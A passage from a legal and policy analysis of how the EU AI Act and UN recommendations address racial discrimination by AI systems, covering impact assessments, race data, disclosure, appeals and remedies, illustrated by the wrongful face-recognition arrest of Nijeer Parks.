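Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, but article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its own system is not high-risk. The provider can do so if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for a later assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the bank's model could not be exempted this way, but a tool that translates applicants' documents for a caseworker might be. Ashwini K.P. notes that only a handful of the world's roughly 6,000 languages have good data for training language models. If the tool mistranslated Somali more often than French, Somali applicants could be disadvantaged before any official made a decision.

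A provider that exempts itself must document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission wanted to abolish the registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a reduced form. According to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The European Union defends the shorter entry as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk, but providers make that judgment about their own systems.

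Providers of systems that do count as high-risk face duties close to those in 68(d). Under article 10, they must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take measures against those biases. They must also state what they assume the data measure. Doing so honestly would have exposed the fault in the cost-based health algorithm. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before sale. The Act doesn't specify the metrics either, so a provider has about as much freedom to choose them as the bank would under 68(d).

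Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment if they are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, or companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how they will handle complaints. The duty applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure.

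| Deployer and use | Article 27 assessment |
|---|---|
| Public health service deciding who is eligible for care | Required |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Required |
| Ordinary company screening job applicants | Not required |
| Public hospital using a device that is high-risk only under Annex I | Not required |
| Operator of a power grid | Not required |

Under 68(d), every organisation in the table would need an assessment. Article 27 also requires less of the assessment itself. The bank would have to describe the risks to group B, but would not have to calculate any of the three measures. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require the authority to approve them before the bank starts using the system. In similar cases, the bank may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider.

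The AI Omnibus lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which privacy law already requires for some processing. ECNL had itself recommended cross-references to avoid duplicate work. EDRi's paper warns that deployers might treat the data protection assessment as a complete substitute, although most organisations use it mainly to review data security, and a loan model can be unfair even if its data is secure.

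### Every system or only risky ones

The best argument for checking every system is that nobody can know which ones are risky without checking. A list of high-risk uses covers only the harms legislators knew about when they wrote it. The European Union concedes in the Omnibus that systems outside the high-risk class can cause harm, and gives biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example. ICERD makes no exception for low-risk discrimination. Providers also have an interest in finding that their own products are safe.

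A requirement to assess "all" AI technologies would cover spam filters and programs that plan delivery routes. A "comprehensive" assessment of each would use up the time of the few people able to do it well, and organisations would probably respond with standard forms that nobody reads. The EU was not ready on time even for high-risk systems. Testing every system for racial bias would also mean collecting racial data almost everywhere.

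States would meet most of these objections if they gave every system a short screening and fully assessed those where the answers show a serious effect on people. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Ashwini K.P. describes, works roughly this way. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. The UN Guiding Principles also allow due diligence to vary with the severity of the risk. This approach fits poorly with the word "comprehensive" in 68(d), but it would serve her purpose better than a uniform duty, provided that outsiders could see and challenge the screening answers. The EU has instead reduced what outsiders can see by shortening the public entry for self-exempted systems.

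### Who takes part

In recommendation 68(j), Ashwini K.P. asks for meaningful consultation on the regulation, development and use of AI with people from "all marginalized racial and ethnic groups" and professionals in the relevant sectors. The people consulted can point out faults that are not visible from data alone. Patients who had struggled to get appointments could have told the designers of the health algorithm why their past costs were low. But she doesn't say who may speak for a group, or what a developer must do with advice it disagrees with. Achiume had gone further, asking for co-design and for minority communities to have decision-making roles.

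Lawmakers often fail even to consult people properly. Ashwini K.P. received reports that Brazil had not effectively consulted people of African descent on its AI legislation. ECNL similarly complains that the Commission held "reality check" meetings on the AI Omnibus mainly with companies and never used the advisory forum that the AI Act provides for.

García Salamanca says the human rights office bases participation on article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which makes it a legal obligation of states rather than just good practice. But article 25 protects the right of citizens to take part in public affairs, so migrants and asylum seekers, whom border systems affect most, would need another legal basis.

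### Race data and article 4a

An assessor has to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to test the bank's model. In 68(k) Ashwini K.P. asks states to invest in disaggregated data across all relevant sectors, so that they can base regulation on evidence of systemic racism, correct faulty datasets and monitor AI's effects on marginalised groups. In 68(l) she adds the conditions of self-identification, transparency, privacy, participation and accountability, repeating Achiume almost word for word.

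Self-identification means that people state their own race or ethnicity, rather than having a clerk or program guess it from a name or face. It respects the person but can weaken the statistics, because people with reason to fear the authorities may decline to answer. The Chinese surveillance of Uighurs that Achiume described shows how a state can monitor an ethnic group once it can identify its members. A later government may also misuse records that an earlier one collected to promote equality.

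EU data protection law forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, extends this exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record their reasons, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

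This helps her aim because a bank that wants to compare approvals by race now has a legal basis for doing so, as does a licensing office whose software is not high-risk. But article 4a creates no general duty to look for bias, and it expressly rules out such a duty for the newly included organisations. Some of its safeguards also make 68(k) harder to carry out. Deleting the data makes it harder to follow a system's effects over the years, and the rule against access by other parties, read literally, would stop a bank from giving the data to an independent auditor.

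ECNL opposes the extension because it conflicts with the principles that organisations should collect as little personal data as possible and only what they need. It says that the Act already had suitable measures for high-risk systems, and that sensitive data are just one of many means of tackling algorithmic discrimination. The health algorithm partly supports the latter point, since a designer could have spotted the fault by asking what costs measure. But the designer would still have needed data on race to measure how much worse Black patients fared or to tell whether a correction had worked.

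Article 4a's safeguards include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, but EDRi's paper warns that advanced AI tools can often work out who is behind the codes. It adds that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse outside the high-risk class, where companies are exempt from most of the Act's other requirements. EDRi fears that using sensitive data will become normal in AI development, especially if the EU adopts the separate Data Omnibus, which would loosen privacy rules further.

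This objection applies more to how lawmakers drafted the permission than to the use of race data itself. A company outside the high-risk class may now process its customers' ethnicity to look for bias, and if it finds any, it doesn't have to tell anyone. Lawmakers could have required companies that use the permission to report their results to a regulator, which would also have given the regulator a reason to inspect how they stored the data.

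## Transparency, appeals and remedies once a system is in use

Checks before launch will miss some faults, so four of Ashwini K.P.'s recommendations concern systems already in use. She asks states to guarantee transparency about automated decisions (68(f)), offer appeals with human review (68(g)), give victims access to remedies (68(h)), and monitor systems continuously, with regular audits (68(m)). Nijeer Parks, the Black man whose arrest in New Jersey she describes, filed a lawsuit that revealed enough detail to test all four recommendations.

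### The arrest of Nijeer Parks

In early 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, were looking for a man who had allegedly shoplifted from a hotel and tried to hit an officer with his car. The man had left behind a fake Tennessee driving licence, fingerprints and a water bottle carrying his DNA, according to Dillon Reisman, a lawyer at the New Jersey branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). A detective emailed a phone photo of the licence to an investigator in New York State, whose face recognition search returned Parks as a match. Within half an hour the detective replied, "that's him". The New York Times' *Another Arrest, and Jail Time, Due to a Bad Facial Recognition Match* (2020) reports that Parks was 30 miles away at the time of the incident.

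The match was weak. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), a court filing in support of Parks that draws on the officers' testimony, describes a blurry, shadowed picture that had lost quality in each of several rounds of copying and resizing. Parks's similarity score was 594 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each product has its own scale and the scores are not probabilities, so this does not mean there was a 59.4 per cent chance that he was the suspect. The request form carried a warning in capital letters that a match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Police still obtained a warrant by citing a "high profile comparison", a term they had apparently made up.

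Parks went to the police station to clear his name and spent ten days in jail, or eleven by his own count. He paid about $5,000 for his defence before the case ended in November 2019 for lack of evidence. He sued, and according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), Woodbridge settled in 2024 for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The Post found no indication that police ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched.

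### What police would have had to disclose

CNN (2021) reported that Parks did not learn what the evidence against him was until after his release. Even then the details were unclear, and his lawyer originally named Clearview AI as the software police had used, according to The Daily Beast's *New Jersey Man Sues Police*. Under 68(f), police should have told Parks at the start that they had found him through face recognition, and should have given him the picture, the score and the name of the product.

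The wording of 68(f) falls short of its purpose. It covers "automated decision-making processes", so Woodbridge could reply that a detective made the decision and the software only suggested a name. It also guarantees transparency only where human rights due diligence has shown that the use of AI is permissible. Read literally, that excludes people harmed by a system that nobody assessed, who need the information most. Ashwini K.P. almost certainly did not intend this, and legislators should extend the right to any system that contributes to a decision, whether or not its use was lawful.

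New Jersey has since adopted part of what she recommends. In June 2026 its Supreme Court considered the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with murder after police ran his Instagram picture through face recognition. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) held for a unanimous court that prosecutors must disclose which tools police used and how they used them. An officer had reported a "positive match". Prosecutors disclosed two searches, and pictures of Miles took the first five places in one, but he ranked eighth of ten candidates in the other. A defence lawyer who has that list can ask why police did not investigate the seven candidates ranked above Miles.

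Knapp (2026) points out in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* that the duty to disclose applies even if prosecutors don't plan to mention face recognition at trial. This is essential because police generally use a match to find a suspect and then rely on witnesses to convict him. But the ruling helps only people already charged in New Jersey. The Washington Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring disclosure. According to the AI Incident Database, Miami police ran about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7 per cent of defendants learned that the technology had been used.

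### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

Opacity makes discrimination especially hard to prove because a claimant usually has to show that a system treated her group worse, but the operator holds the other people's results. Trade secrecy is another barrier. In *Miles*, the court did not order disclosure of the program's source code, but left open whether Miles could later show a "particularized need" for it.

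Requiring defendants to show that undisclosed evidence would have helped them can be circular, because they may need the evidence to show this. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Florida police identified Willie Lynch through face recognition but did not disclose this at his trial. The software had given the match only one star for confidence. A court rejected Lynch's complaint because he had not shown a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the outcome.

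Face recognition software normally stays fixed between versions, contrary to Ashwini K.P.'s claim that algorithms constantly update themselves. It converts each face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a database. Police may add photographs to the database every day, so the same picture can produce different candidates a month later even though the model has not changed.

An expert could reconstruct a search years later if police had kept the picture, the software version, the settings and a copy of the database. If the system learns continuously, its operator would also have to save successive versions of the model. Legislators can require organisations to keep these records, so the problem is more tractable than Ashwini K.P. suggests. Software is also easier to test than an official in one way, because an examiner can submit the same loan application twice, changing only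 the postcode, and compare the results, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application.

It is still hard to explain why a large model gave a particular score. Its developer could publish the millions of numbers that make up the model without revealing the reason, so "full transparency" in that sense would be useless to Parks and perhaps to his expert as well. A more practical standard would require disclosing that a system was used, its input and output, how often it errs for each racial group, and what people did with the result. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. It held that handing over a complex formula is not enough under data protection law, and that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed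 the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

The emails, the warrant application and the ignored fingerprints explain Parks's arrest better than the source code would. But none of this proves that race caused the match, and discrimination claims under the US Constitution generally require proof of discriminatory purpose. Parks sued over false arrest and related wrongs, for which he did not have to prove racial discrimination, and the settlement did not resolve whether there had been any.

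Shifting the burden of proof would help claimants who cannot get the evidence they need. EU equality law already does this once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large group, the employer must prove that the system is fair. A court could treat an opaque scoring model the same way. The claimant would still need figures for the group, so 68(f) depends on the disaggregated data that Ashwini K.P. requests in 68(k).

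### Appeals and human review

Several people reviewed the match before Parks went to jail. The New York investigator selected him, the detective agreed, and a second Woodbridge officer confirmed the identification. But that officer knew the software had produced a match, and saw only one photograph instead of a line-up. The ACLU cites research in which people choosing a face from a list of candidates made mistakes about half the time. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Since face recognition finds people who look like the suspect, a reviewer who only compares faces is likely to repeat the software's mistake.

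Human review under 68(g) would have helped Parks only if an independent reviewer had examined the fingerprints and his alibi within days and had the power to order his release. A criminal trial is a form of appeal with human review, but waiting months for one puts pressure on innocent people, and Lesley notes that Parks considered a plea deal. Ashwini K.P. sets no time limit for appeals and does not say who should sit on the appeal body. She does require that the body be able to assess racially discriminatory effects, which would be difficult for a reviewer who sees one case at a time.

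Her British example shows what people may do when appeals are inadequate. After the government cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, teachers in England estimated their pupils' A-level grades and ranked them in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades to fit each school's past results. If a school with 20 pupils in a subject usually had one top grade a year and its teachers now predicted four, the algorithm would give the top grade to the pupil ranked first and lower the other three, however good they were. For classes of five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates, which favoured private schools because their classes tend to be smaller.

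Ashwini K.P. writes that 40 per cent of students had their scores downgraded. In England, about 39 per cent of grades were downgraded, and one student could receive several grades. Students could not appeal directly, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours. Students protested in the streets, and four days after the results came out, the government let everyone keep their teacher's estimate if it was higher. By then, universities had given some places to other applicants.

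The students won a faster and broader remedy than thousands of separate appeals could have provided, but that remedy depended on their numbers and on national publicity. People refused individually by a welfare office or a border system rarely have either. The case is also weaker evidence about race than its place in her report suggests. The documented divide was between types of school, and Ofqual's own equality analysis reported no new bias by ethnicity. Returning to teachers' estimates would not have removed any racial bias those estimates contained.

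### The five forms of remedy

Article 6 of ICERD requires states to provide effective protection and remedies against racial discrimination through national courts and other institutions. It also gives victims the right to seek "just and adequate reparation or satisfaction" for any damage. Parks could not have sued under Article 6, because the United States ratified the treaty on the understanding that people cannot enforce it directly in American courts.

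In 68(h) Ashwini K.P. asks for remedies in five forms, which she takes from principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005.

| Form | Meaning | What Parks got |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Restoring the victim's earlier position | Release and an end to the charges |
| Compensation | Money for damage that can be assessed | $300,000 |
| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal or social help | None reported |
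| Satisfaction | Acknowledgement, apology or disclosure of the truth | No admission of wrongdoing |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes to stop it happening again | None reported |

Reisman had warned that a victory in court would not oblige the Woodbridge police to change their practices. By contrast, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that Detroit would pay Robert Williams, another wrongly accused Black man, $300,000 and also change how its police use the technology. Detroit officers must now find independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone the software has identified. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, the city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which officers had used face recognition to get a warrant, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for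 four years. Both men received the same amount, but only Williams negotiated a settlement that also protects other people.

The 2005 principles cover "gross violations" of human rights, such as torture, so a government could correctly object that their text does not extend to a refused loan. However, the principles also state that they do not limit the remedies for other violations, and the UN Human Rights Committee lists much the same measures for ordinary breaches of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including restitution, public apologies and changes in law and practice. The five forms are therefore a useful list from which to choose remedies. Ashwini K.P. asks for mechanisms that "ensure" all five, which is excessive for most AI discrimination. A wrongly refused borrower, for example, needs a fresh decision and perhaps compensation, but seldom rehabilitation.

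Guarantees of non-repetition matter more for AI than for many individual human errors, because a faulty model repeats its mistake for everyone it scores, while a biased clerk affects the people at one counter. A lender that compensates one applicant without fixing the model may treat such payments as a cost of business. Courts or regulators need the power to make the lender correct the model and look for other people it harmed, most of whom will never complain.

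### Monitoring and the count by race

Monitoring under 68(m) should find faults that individual complaints miss. The Washington Post obtained detailed enough records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after software identified them, without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those 15 broke their own rules by doing so. A routine audit could have revealed this, but few departments keep records of their searches.

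An auditor needs the numbers of searches, matches, arrests and errors for each racial group, because counts of wrongful arrests don't show how much of the racial disparity comes from the software. Of the eight wrongful arrests the Post had identified by January 2025, seven were of Black people, and Lesley put the publicly known total of wrongful arrests at 14 by August 2026. Lesley cites a review of New Orleans in which 14 of 15 search requests in a year concerned Black suspects. If every search carried the same risk of a false arrest, 93 per cent of the victims there would still be Black. Better software would reduce the total without changing that share, so the city would also have to examine whom its officers choose to search for.

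Ashwini K.P. does not say in 68(m) that auditors must be independent or publish their findings. Both would matter in a place like Woodbridge, where the department would otherwise be judging its own arrests.

### Rights after the decision in the EU

A European in Parks's position would have more formal rights. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use Annex III systems to make or assist decisions about them. For policing, however, it defers to a separate data protection directive, which lets states delay or withhold information to protect investigations. He could not look up the system in the public register either, because police systems are listed in a closed section. For other systems, the register mostly lists products. Public authorities must record which ones they use, but private banks need not, so a rejected applicant cannot look up which system a bank used on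 her. The register also no longer includes providers' reasons for declaring their own systems exempt, so outsiders have lost the easiest way to challenge an exemption.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help, so it avoids the gap in 68(f). But it excludes critical infrastructure, other laws may restrict it, and it will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

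Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision but does not have to decide the person's case. Data protection law is stronger because a regulator must tell complainants the outcome, which they can challenge in court. It also gives people a right to human intervention when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The AI Act contains no general right of appeal like the one in 68(g).

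Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination, may be more useful than either right. Article 77 lets the authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents that the Act requires companies to keep. If the documents do not settle whether discrimination occurred, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test of a high-risk system. With enough money and technical staff, an agency can supply the missing evidence by examining thousands of decisions, where a claimant sees only one.

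Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty resembles recommendation 68(m), but providers depend on their customers for much of the information, and police may withhold sensitive operational data.

The Act itself gives victims no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make damages claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026,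 treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its recitals rule out liability for discrimination alone.

Victims must therefore rely on older laws. A patient or borrower can use the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers health care, education, employment and services. It requires effective penalties, which may include compensation. The directive does not cover ordinary policing, but a man wrongly jailed after a face recognition match could claim damages for unlawful use of his data, or for unlawful detention under the European Convention on Human Rights. He might recover as much as Parks did and, like him, could win without any court deciding whether the system discriminated by race.
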